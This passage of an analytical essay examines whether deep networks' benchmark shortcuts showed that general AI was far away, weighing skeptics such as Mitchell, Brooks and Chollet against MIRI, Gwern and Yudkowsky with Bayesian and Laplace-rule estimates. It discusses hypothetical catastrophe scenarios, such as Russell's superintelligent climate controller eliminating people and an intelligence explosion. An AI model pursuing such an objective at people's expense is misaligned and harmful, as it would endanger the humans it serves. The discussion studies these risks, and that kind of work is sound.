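Her one sentence on superintelligence contrasts it with the danger that people will trust AI systems too much and give them too much autonomy, which she called the most dangerous aspect of AI. Marcus had raised a similar worry in 2014 about weak programs with a lot of control. She ranked misplaced trust above superintelligence as a danger, but did not say how likely she thought the danger from superintelligence was.

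Much of the argument depends on the word "understand", which Mitchell knew was hard to define. The month before the op-ed appeared, she and two other computer scientists, Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song, had gathered thirty researchers from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields for a three-day workshop on the barrier of meaning. Mitchell (2020) reports in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* that everyone there shared the intuition that AI lacked humanlike understanding, but that the terms were ill-defined. So the participants listed things that go along with understanding in people and animals, including an early grasp of objects and causes, the habit of actively seeking information, and the ability to model one's own thinking.

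One participant suggested a test of whether a machine understands a word such as "jump". The machine should jump when asked, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently when people are near. The test illustrates well what the skeptics meant by understanding, since each part uses the same concept in a new situation.

Other participants doubted that any fixed test could show understanding. One said that any set challenge probably contains "cheap tricks" that a simple algorithm can exploit. Researchers wrote the Winograd Schema questions specifically to rule out such tricks, but others later found subtle biases that let statistical models do well anyway. If this is right, a high score on a benchmark can never be enough to show understanding. A skeptic could also always attribute a machine's success to an undiscovered trick, unless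 the skeptic had specified beforehand what would count as evidence of understanding, as the jumping test at least does.

In both the workshop report and her 2021 paper, Mitchell left open whether bigger networks would be enough. Her confidence in 2018 was therefore the personal judgement of someone with long experience of the field.

### Adding up the grocery bill

By the autumn of 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had published *Human Compatible*, a book about the danger of giving a very capable machine the wrong objective. In an op-ed, he imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that is charged with returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by eliminating people. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, replied that such forecasts rest on flawed intuitions about intelligence.

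Mitchell doubted that one machine could combine all the traits this scenario requires. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Russell's view builds on, includes general wisdom and social skills, so the imagined machine exceeds people in flexible, general intelligence. It also keeps the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, but lacks the common sense to see what is wrong with its plan for the climate. Mitchell argued that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system whose parts, including emotions, desires and a sense of self, can't easily be separated. Even the biases that look like defects may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, since evolution shaped human thinking largely for life in groups.

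Mitchell illustrated this with a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not". Your neurons do complex calculations all the time, but you can't use them directly to add up your grocery bill. The thinking part of a machine might likewise have no access to its arithmetic circuits.

This is a clever point, and Hofstadter's barrier would make the machine less strange on the inside, but the machine would keep most of the advantages that worry Russell. A person who can't use their own neurons to add can use a calculator, and a thinking program could presumably use one too, with a much faster connection than fingers and eyes. Even if it couldn't add quickly "in its head", it would get the sum almost at once. The same goes for searching documents or copying files.

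Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove her broader claim that general intelligence is inseparable from human-like limitations. In a parenthesis, she wrote that general AI, if anyone ever creates it, "will take many decades, if not centuries". No experiment supports this estimate. Her only remark in the op-ed about what existing systems can do is that the best machines remain far below people outside fairly narrow domains such as chess and Go. If intelligence is as complex as she believed, that is a reason to expect slow progress, but it gives little basis for choosing between forty years and four hundred.

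Mitchell also reported the main opposing argument, made by Bostrom, Russell and others, that superintelligence would be so momentous that even a small chance of it in the foreseeable future was reason to start preparing. A critic can reply that the chance is negligible or that preparing now would be useless, and in her closing remarks Mitchell mostly argued the second. Without more insight into intelligence, she wrote, speculation about aligning such a machine will stay in the realm of science fiction and can't be a basis for policy. This is a serious objection to writing detailed rules for an imagined machine, but it gives much less reason to think the machine would be safe once built. For that, she relied on her view that a machine's goals would develop along with its intelligence.

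Mitchell adapted part of this op-ed from her book of the same year, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, which also includes the story of the student's network that sorted animal photographs by their blurred backgrounds. Common sense connects that story to the op-ed's argument. A network that detects blur has no concept of an animal, and Mitchell thinks the concepts and everyday knowledge it lacks are part of general intelligence. On this view, existing networks are far from general intelligence, and a machine that had it would also have common sense, unlike Russell's climate controller.

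As in Davis's case, the shortcut experiments are evidence only about how far existing networks were from general intelligence, not about what a generally intelligent machine would be like.

### Four fallacies

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) combines Mitchell's discussion of shortcuts with the criticism of Bostrom and Russell. She starts with failed predictions. Several car companies had promised self-driving cars by 2020, and in 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such optimism had twice ended in an AI winter, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to put "artificial intelligence" on job applications. She blames the repeated overconfidence partly on four mistaken assumptions.

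One fallacy is the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program is a step towards it. People said this of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

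Another assumption is that whatever people find easy must be easy for machines. The deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate, either then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thinks this badly underestimates how much happens in that second. Recognising what is in front of you and walking down a crowded pavement feel effortless because the work is unconscious, but they have proved harder to automate than chess. When DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains, she asked whom it was challenging for. Marcus had pointed out that charades is far harder than Go for a machine, because it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

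Mitchell discusses the shortcut experiments under "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for labels that credit a program with more than it does. McDermott wrote that a programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead himself, and would do better to call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. Mitchell applies the term to the names of benchmarks. By 2021 the best systems had outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But such benchmarks tested only limited versions of the skills in their names, and many allowed shortcuts.

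The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer with enough processing power and the right software would match a person. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, had said that the biggest networks were a few orders of magnitude short of the brain's trillions of connections, and that he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell cites work in psychology, neuroscience and linguistics suggesting that thought depends on the body. For example, people understand many abstract ideas through physical ones, as when they call a greeting warm. She then discusses emotions and social life, and turns to the machines that Bostrom and Russell imagine. These seem to her to have a purely rational intelligence, which she says nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports.

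The paper explains well why people overestimate AI, but it is a weaker guide to how far away general AI is. Mitchell gives no date of her own in it, which is more careful than her parenthetical remark in 2019. If nobody understands intelligence well enough to predict when general AI will arrive, there is reason to doubt forecasts of "centuries" as well as "the mid-2020s".

All of Mitchell's evidence about the unity of intelligence comes from humans and other animals. People can't separate reasoning from emotion, but they are one kind of mind with one evolutionary history. Mitchell says only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated, and in her workshop report she had described the ideas about embodiment as controversial. Her evidence is a reason not to take a coldly rational superintelligence for granted, but it doesn't rule one out.

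### Playing Frisbee in the park

Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot company iRobot and a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, argued more directly from the weakness of current systems to a conclusion about risk. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes how well a machine does a task from the competence we would expect of a person who did it equally well.

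His first example was chess. Programs on ordinary laptops outranked every human player, but they worked by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Such a program couldn't explain why a move was good, except that it led to positions where the opponent had worse options. It also couldn't draw general lessons from a game and teach them to someone, as a human player can.

He then turned to a deep network that had correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. The network could give each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby, but it did not represent how a baby's parts fit together. Brooks thought that a grotesque collage of eyes and feet might therefore fool it, and he added that the network would be useless for telling a robot where to hold the bottle. He reasoned from how the network worked and reported no experiment with such a collage, whereas Jia and Liang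 had measured what happened when they changed the input.

Brooks concluded that fears of runaway AI conquering humanity were "not even remotely well grounded". He argued that people saw an AI perform a task, assumed it had the competence of a person who could do the same, and then imagined what something that competent might do. He compared this to seeing a more efficient car engine and deciding that warp drives must be coming soon.

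This works well against people who became frightened because a computer had won at chess or labelled a photograph, since it traces their fear to a mistake. But people can also fear AI because of the argument that Mitchell reported in 2019, which doesn't depend on any recent performance. Even someone who thinks existing programs are hopelessly narrow can accept it. Brooks himself admitted that nobody knew how hard the remaining research would be, and he recalled that many researchers had wrongly been sure back-propagation had no future.

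Two years later, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. He posted the essay on his website on 7 September, and MIT Technology Review published an adapted version as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He repeated the distinction with a new example. If a person tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in the park, you can assume they also know roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee, whether it is edible, and whether a three-month-old can play. A program that produces the same caption has none of this knowledge.

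The 2017 essay also contains arguments about danger unrelated to brittleness. Brooks argued that less capable machines would arrive long before any evil superintelligence, with grumpy and annoying ones first and belligerent ones later. People would gain a lot of experience along the way and would change both the machines and the world. He thought that pessimists, like Hollywood films, instead imagined a superintelligence dropped into the world exactly as it is now. He allowed that there might be challenges, but not sudden and unexpected ones.

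A person could accept this even if general AI were only ten years away. It requires that capability grow gradually, that the faults of early machines be visible, and that people correct those faults before building the next generation. Brooks argues for gradual growth but mostly assumes the other two.

Brooks also argued that new technology spreads slowly. The US Air Force still flew bombers from 1962, and factories still used a kind of controller introduced in 1968. This argument helps correct forecasts about robots in factories. It matters less for a system that acts through computers because, as Brooks noted, companies such as Facebook can release new software almost hourly at practically no cost.

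Brooks warned against assuming that exponential growth will continue when predicting the pace of research. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once a device could hold all the music and video anyone reasonably wanted. Brooks regarded the success of deep learning as an isolated event, thirty years in the making. He expected other such events but knew of no law governing how often they come, so his forecast of slow progress allowed for a surprise.

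His sharpest remark was about people who told him he didn't understand how powerful general AI would be. He replied that this was not an argument. Nobody knows how to build such a thing or whether it can exist, he said, so its properties are "completely unknown", and people talk about it as if it were magic. That is a fair complaint about claims that no evidence could refute. But if the properties are unknown, nobody can say that they are harmless either.

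### Chollet's rocket and his robot apocalypse

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, gave a more technical account of what the networks couldn't do. *The limitations of deep learning*, one of two Keras Blog posts from July 2017, describes a network as a chain of simple geometric transformations. Each input is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each layer moves the points a little, until those that belong together end up in the same place. Chollet compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Because back-propagation adjusts the network in small steps, the transformation has to be smooth, and the network needs examples packed densely enough to determine its shape.

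Chollet concluded from this that networks were capable only of "local generalization", which means handling inputs very close to their training data. People are capable of "extreme generalization", which means adapting to unfamiliar situations with little or no new data. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, while human engineers work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. If a network were learning to steer a body through city traffic, the body would have to die thousands of times before the network learned to avoid cars, and the network would have to relearn most of this in the next city.

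This is close to Marcus's point about interpolation and extrapolation, except that Marcus had allowed that infinite data might make up for the weakness. Chollet wrote that no amount of data would enable deep-learning models to do anything that requires reasoning or long-term planning, and that more layers and more data would only superficially relieve the problem. He imagined a dataset of millions of plain-English descriptions of software features, each paired with the code engineers had written for it. He said that a deep-learning model trained on it still could not read a product description and produce the program.

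This claim is definite enough to check easily later, but it depends on what one counts as a deep-learning model. In the companion post on the Keras Blog, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet noted that a recurrent network, which applies the same transformation repeatedly, is somewhat less limited than a network that applies it once. He expected future systems to add many more elements of ordinary programming, such as conditional branches and stored variables, and to assemble new programs from a growing library of parts. He thought such a system could achieve extreme generalisation and that one might call it a general AI.

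Chollet dismissed the danger even on the assumption that the limits of deep learning had been overcome and general AI had been built. He told his readers not to expect a "singularitarian robot apocalypse", which he called a pure fantasy that came from misunderstanding both intelligence and technology. He added that this critique "does not belong here". So he did not infer low risk from the shallowness of deep networks.

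The dates suggest the same thing. Chollet's website lists his essay "The Singularity Is Not Coming" from August 2012, five years before his critique of deep learning. He based it on the observation that scientific progress had stayed linear while resources for science had grown exponentially. The site also lists "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" from November 2017, where he made the critique he had left out in July.

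An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far exceed human intelligence. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of why this won't happen. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation, so a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. The environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and most of that intelligence is stored in civilisation. On this view, a better brain alone would not achieve much.

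The longest reply came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) goes through the essay passage by passage. In one quoted passage, Chollet wrote that the AIs of the day were "hyper specialized" in tasks such as playing Go, but added that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. He was using narrow AI as one example of a rule about all intelligence. In July he had contrasted networks with people, who could generalise to radically new situations, but in November he described both as specialised. The two positions are compatible if human generalisation is wide but limited, although the emphasis is very different.

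Chollet supported the rule with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI answered with a coin whose bias is unknown. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, a formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next flip is heads as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 151/227, or about two thirds, that the next flip is heads. The rule assumes nothing about any particular coin, and it learns the bias of whichever coin is flipped. It would be worthless in a world where every sequence of flips was equally likely, because even a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next flip. The theorem averages over worlds like that. Our world has regularities, and a method that detects more kinds of regularity will do better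 in more situations. A person who sees heads, tails, tails repeated many times soon predicts each flip, while Laplace's rule only approaches a one-third probability of heads.

MIRI seems clearly right about this. Humans can be more general than octopuses in every way that matters, and people have walked on the moon, though evolution didn't prepare them for it. The theorem gives no reason why a machine couldn't be more general than humans.

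The argument about culture is harder to settle. MIRI pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaGo had started from many human games, and that its successor AlphaGo Zero became far better than people in three days by playing against itself. In Go, at least, human players' accumulated knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules are fixed and a computer can simulate them perfectly. Few scientific or political problems are like that, and Chollet could reasonably say that a machine working on them would have to wait for results from the real world.

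MIRI argued only that Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion failed, and did not claim to have shown that one would happen. If Chollet was right, he ruled out only a sudden leap. Machines that improved over several decades, with the help of a whole economy, could still become much more capable than people. In March 2018 Chollet wrote an essay on what did worry him about AI, and in his one-line summary he pleaded against using AI to manipulate people.

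### Eighty fellows and a date

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked distinguished AI researchers when they thought superintelligence would arrive. He surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 of them replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni used the result to argue that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat.

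The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the case for concern did not depend on superintelligence being imminent. Russell had himself answered Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so its largest group, 54 people, included one of the best-known people warning about the danger.

The survey covered only timing. A fellow who expected superintelligence in thirty years and was frightened of it would have given the same answer as one who expected it in five hundred years and never thought about it. Hardly any of those who replied thought it was close, but three quarters expected it eventually. These results don't conflict much with surveys that sound more optimistic. In her 2021 paper, Mitchell cites two, published in 2016 and 2018, in which the median researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. Twenty-five years after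 Etzioni's survey is 2041, so someone who expected human-level AI by 2045 and superintelligence soon afterwards could still have given the majority's answer.

Whether a distant danger deserves attention now depends on both when it will arrive and how long it would take to learn to control it. If the work needs forty years and the machine is fifty years away, the work must start soon. If the work needs five years, or if nobody can usefully begin until the machine's design is known, it can wait. Etzioni did not ask about this in his survey. Russell kept answering critics on the subject, and he based *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* on a chapter of *Human Compatible*. Mitchell's op-ed that autumn was a stronger response to him than the survey, because she objected mainly to the kind of machine he imagined, and that objection would have applied whatever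 the date.

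## Did shallow success show that general AI was far away?

Etzioni's survey collected dates without reasons. Marcus, Davis, Mitchell, Brooks and Chollet all gave reasons, and the weakness of existing networks was usually among them, but none of them wrote out the whole route from that weakness to a conclusion about catastrophe. Assembled from their different texts, it runs roughly like this:

1. Deep networks got many of their high benchmark scores by using shortcuts.
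2. So the networks did not understand the tasks.
3. The lack of understanding comes from the method. Scaling, which means giving a model more parameters, data and computation without a new kind of method, will not cure it.
4. So general AI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, and is a long way off.
5. So the risk of an AI catastrophe is low, or at least not urgent.

The skeptics supported their claims about shortcuts and understanding with experiments, such as Jia and Liang's test with added sentences. Marcus and Chollet argued that the method was at fault by reasoning from how networks work, while Mitchell left that question open.

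The skeptics offered less support for steps 4 and 5. Step 4 combines two claims, that ideas are missing and that finding them will take a long time, and the skeptics argued mostly for the first. Davis and Mitchell both spoke of decades or more, but neither explained how they got that estimate from the difficulty of the problem. Step 5 is nearly always implicit. Davis came closest to stating it when he told Long that his views on the difficulty of human-level AI informed his opinion of the risk. Brooks went almost directly from the networks' lack of competence to the conclusion that fears of runaway AI were baseless. Chollet didn't make the inference, since he had separate reasons for dismissing the danger.

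### What a shortcut is evidence for

Suppose someone in 2018 reads that computers have overtaken people at reading, and decides that general AI must be closer than they had thought. Then they hear about Jia and Liang's experiment. The headline no longer supports their conclusion, so they should go back to roughly what they believed before they saw it. But they don't yet have a reason to think general AI is further away than they originally believed.

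To count against the future of deep learning, a finding has to be more likely if the method is a dead end than if the method will eventually work. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let $S$ be the claim that scaling will lead to general AI, and $F$ the finding that a network with a high score was using a shortcut. Then

$$P(S\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F\mid S)\,P(S)+P(F\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)}.$$

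The following numbers are invented. Someone starts out 20% confident that scaling will work. They expect to find shortcuts with probability 0.95 if the method is a dead end, and with probability 0.80 if it will scale, since a method that works at a large size might still pick up shortcuts at a small one. After one such finding, their confidence is

$$\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{0.80\times 0.20+0.95\times 0.80}=\frac{0.16}{0.92}\approx 0.17.$$

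So the finding lowers their estimate from 20% to about 17%. If they had expected a promising method to show shortcuts only 10% of the time, the same finding would have lowered it to below 3%. The size of the drop depends almost entirely on that probability, which the experiments don't measure.

Many independent findings could add up. Ten of them, each with the original invented probabilities, would lower the 20% to about 4%. But the experiments of the 2010s were not independent, because most of them tested networks of the same few types at similar sizes. Anyone who already knew that such networks took shortcuts had little reason to be surprised by another case, whichever view of scaling they held.

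There is also reason to expect shallow successes early on, whatever the method's prospects. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), points out that people are unsure how much thinking a task requires and how easily a program can do without it. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will therefore tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. On this account, researchers learned something about progress in AI from Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they learned more about chess. Brooks would have agreed. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was different because its techniques looked fairly general to him, though he admitted that anyone could argue the opposite.

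A trend would be better evidence than any single failure. Finding that networks a thousand times larger relied on shortcuts just as much would be much more likely if deep learning were a dead end than if it were not. By 2019 researchers had little evidence about such trends, and what they had was mixed.

### Shortcuts as a stage of learning

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text). Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a network's connections. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it on millions of web pages and then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, it reached an F1 score of 55. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, without using the more than 127,000 training examples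 available to them. Across the tasks, each tenfold increase in the model's size improved performance by a similar amount.

BERT had learned its telltale words from the argument test's training examples, but GPT-2 never saw CoQA's, so it couldn't have picked up their quirks. It could still have used shortcuts that work on text generally, such as choosing a phrase that shares words with the question, and its score of 55 was not high.

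The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander found GPT-2 exciting anyway. Interweave Consulting (2019) reports that he wrote a series of posts calling it a significant step towards general AI. In one of them, Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he describes the brain as a prediction machine that builds a model of the world because the model helps it predict. For example, having the concept of a bird helps you anticipate a chirping noise, and also lets you infer that a winged animal is probably nearby and that the noise may stop if you shoot it. Alexander thought it would be an exaggeration to say that the brain only predicts. He compared GPT-2's rambling stories to dreams, and in a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes he put the best AI of 2019 on a level with "a brain running at 5% capacity". So he agreed with the skeptics that the system was weak, but disagreed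 with them about whether a weak predictor and a strong one differ in kind.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen used this to reply directly to the argument from shortcuts. Gwern was responding to GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which had 175 billion parameters and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that can grow, making it larger and training it on more varied data will produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour without further inventions.

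Gwern accepts that networks take shortcuts, but thinks they abandon them once they have enough data and capacity. A network learning addition can store tens of thousands of sums as separate facts in the space it would need for a general procedure, so with little data it will memorise. The internet contains far too many sums to store. As training goes on, the memorised table has to keep growing and still fails on new cases, until the simplest thing that fits the data is a procedure for adding.

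He reports a case that resembles the Breakout experiment. In Procgen and CoinRun, collections of video-game levels for testing learning programs, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others. Programs trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen. Kansky and colleagues had trained A3C on the standard version of one game, so its trouble with a raised paddle may have come more from that narrow training than from deep learning itself.

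The most interesting part of the essay explains why understanding would come last. A language model's error, or loss, is the average surprise per character,

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the character that actually came next. A model that considers all 256 possible values of a byte equally likely has a loss of 8 bits. By Gwern's rough figures, learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, learning words brings it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. Somewhere between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences. People playing the same guessing game reach about 0.7.

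Most of the improvement therefore comes from shallow regularities. If a sentence says that Janelle ate ice cream because she likes sweet things, a model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" loses one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly affects the loss. Gwern argued that the last few tenths of a bit depend on common sense, logic and an understanding of other people's motives, and that a model which matched people on those last tenths would have to understand what they understand.

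A skeptic can accept every step of this argument and still doubt that training will ever produce a nearly perfect predictor, since the argument shows only what such a predictor would need. Gwern said that the argument had never convinced him by itself, and listed several ways it could fail. There might not be enough text in existence, the models might need to be absurdly large, or the design might be unable to represent abstractions. The shortage of text is close to Marcus's objection that the world contains too much novelty for any finite dataset. Gwern changed his mind because GPT-3 had kept improving along the predicted curve well past the size at which he had expected the gains to shrink.

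The curve itself has a gap, which Gwern acknowledged. Using a formula from the published research, with $C$ the computation used in training in petaflop/s-days, he estimated the loss as

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}.$$

(This is loss per token, a word or part of a word, so it can't be compared with the figures per character.) GPT-3 had used about 3,640 such units, which gives 1.73. A thousand times more computation would give 1.24. When asked what a model with that loss could do, Gwern said he didn't know and that, as far as he could tell, nobody else did either. The skeptics had no measure of how far away understanding was, and although proponents of scaling could measure loss, they couldn't tell what abilities a given loss would bring.

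Marcus and Mitchell had both looked at GPT-2 by then, and neither denied that its text was good. Mitchell compared an earlier text generator to a dripping tap and GPT-2 to Niagara Falls. Marcus, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, mentioned Alexander's post and granted that the model worked remarkably well in many ways, but he did not count fluent text as understanding. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* makes a similar case from a position closer to the scaling camp. It predicts that bigger models will be very useful, and will get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, without becoming "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. On this view, general AI might still need something else even if the loss kept falling as predicted.

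Others did change their minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that ten years earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods would work as well as they had with faster computers and more data, and that honesty required him to change his view. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern wrote that the hypothesis was holding up two years after GPT-3, and that many researchers had at first considered GPT-3 a disappointment.

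### Fifty years away

Even if the skeptics were right about scaling and general AI does need new ideas, they would still have to say how long those ideas will take. Yudkowsky thought that almost nobody could know this. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

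These are selected cases, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He argued that experts who can't see how to do something feel much the same two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before it. Other people can therefore learn very little from the experts' feeling that it is far off.

A reader's comment under the essay gives a neat model of this. Roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. On average this takes twenty rolls, and just before the 1 comes up you will still expect, quite correctly, to need twenty more. The model also shows that a long average wait is compatible with a fair chance of an early arrival, because the probability of at least one 1 in the next five rolls is

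$$1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^5\approx 23\%.$$

If ideas in AI arrive anything like this, which is roughly how Brooks described them, then "probably decades away" still leaves a considerable chance that AI will arrive soon. The comparison is imperfect, because real research gives some signs of progress. Another reader, who thought AI was further off than Yudkowsky did, objected along these lines that seeing no evidence of imminent AI is at least weak evidence that it isn't imminent.

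Yudkowsky found three reasons for distance in articles by heads of AI laboratories and similar people. They didn't know how to build general AI, they knew how painful it was to get anything working, and they saw every day how stupid their systems were and how little common sense they had. To the complaint about painful work he replied that tools improve quickly. By his estimate, one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks about five years earlier. (He had the figure partly from people who answered him on Twitter, whose credentials he didn't know.)

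The complaint that current systems are stupid is an everyday version of the skeptics' argument. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who waits for machines to seem smart in conversation is waiting for general AI itself, so this can't serve as an early warning. But he was too quick to equate the two. A later reader remarked that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was therefore general AI already. Systems had reached an intermediate stage, in which they talked impressively while people still disputed what they understood. That dispute tends to support Yudkowsky's larger claim that no sign would ever persuade everybody. He called such a sign a fire alarm because an alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, even though smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire.

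The essay's best-known passage describes a conference panel where several famous researchers agreed that general AI was very far off, while two others kept quiet. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. He got two tentative answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored between 50 and 60%. A few months later there was an unexpected advance, and a colleague found him an example that reached 70%. Yudkowsky said that the prediction still stood, with a year left to run.

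Yudkowsky concluded that most confident claims about how far away general AI was came from "no models" of future progress. The anecdote doesn't quite establish that. He had asked the panel to locate the boundary of what was possible, and a person can be sure that something is far beyond a boundary without knowing where the boundary is. You can be certain that your neighbour won't jump over his house, for example, without knowing how high he can jump. The panel's answers may also have been affected by the presence of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who Yudkowsky joked would have had his company do anything insufficiently impossible.

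Even so, someone who is sure about the house has seen many people jump. The panellists had no comparable experience of general AI, so it is fair to ask what evidence they had. Gwern asked skeptics a similar question in 2020, and added that experts' reassurances were meaningless because experts would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. By Bayes' rule, that conclusion follows if the premise is right. The premise doesn't fit Chollet or Davis, though, since each had named tasks by which people could later check his view.

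Surveys give little help, because the answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. One that Grace and colleagues published in 2017 asked 352 researchers about full automation in two ways. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Those asked the same about every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years, which is 77 years sooner. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were making up numbers to suit the social mood. A reader offered a more mundane explanation, which is that the first group had already estimated dates for particular occupations and may have wanted to put "all of them" safely after the last.

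### The record of failed forecasts

Optimists had been forecasting human-level AI since the field began and had been wrong every time, which gave the skeptics a better argument than their private sense of difficulty. Stanford HAI's conversation with Oren Etzioni about GPT-3 includes two examples. When a 1950s program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, people thought that human-level intelligence was near, and they later had similar hopes for expert systems. The conversation describes GPT-3 as "déjà vu all over again", a remarkable mechanism that people were once more mistaking for a sign that human-level AI was near.

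This is a strong reason to distrust excitement about any one system. It says less about dates. Laplace's rule of succession, which MIRI had used against Chollet, gives a crude idea of how much. Count each year since 1956, when the field got its name, as a trial in which general AI failed to arrive. By 2019 there had been 63. After $N$ failures and no successes, the rule gives the chance of at least one success in the next $k$ trials as

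$$\frac{k}{N+k+1}.$$

For the next fifty years this is 50/114, or about 44%. For the next two hundred it is 200/264, or about 76%. These figures are not reliable forecasts, because the rule uses no information about AI beyond the record of failure and treats every year alike. But even someone who considers only that record, and ignores all the progress, has no basis for expecting centuries of safety.

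Forecasters who said "never" or "not for ages" have a poor record too. Russell recalls, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently said that nobody would ever usefully extract atomic energy. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued that people should be skeptical both of confident claims that human-level AI was coming soon and of confident claims that it was very far away. He cited a review of more than a thousand technology forecasts in which trend lines and other quantitative methods did better than expert opinion, but noted that such methods are hard to use where the outcome depends on new algorithms.

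### Two chances multiplied

So far this concerns only when general AI might arrive. The step to low risk brings in a further quantity. Let $G$ be the event that general AI arrives within some period, and $C$ the event that it causes a catastrophe in that time. Then

$$P(C)=P(G)\times P(C\mid G),$$

leaving aside whatever harm weaker systems might do. Long proposed the same division in the AI Impacts interview, when he asked Davis how much of his low estimate came from the odds of AI arriving and how much from the odds of trouble if it did.

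Davis did not estimate how likely general AI was to arrive. If it has a 50% chance of arriving within two hundred years, his total catastrophic risk of under 1% requires the risk given arrival to be under 2%. With the 76% chance from Laplace's rule, the risk given arrival must be under about 1.3%. So the distance of general AI can't justify his estimate on its own.

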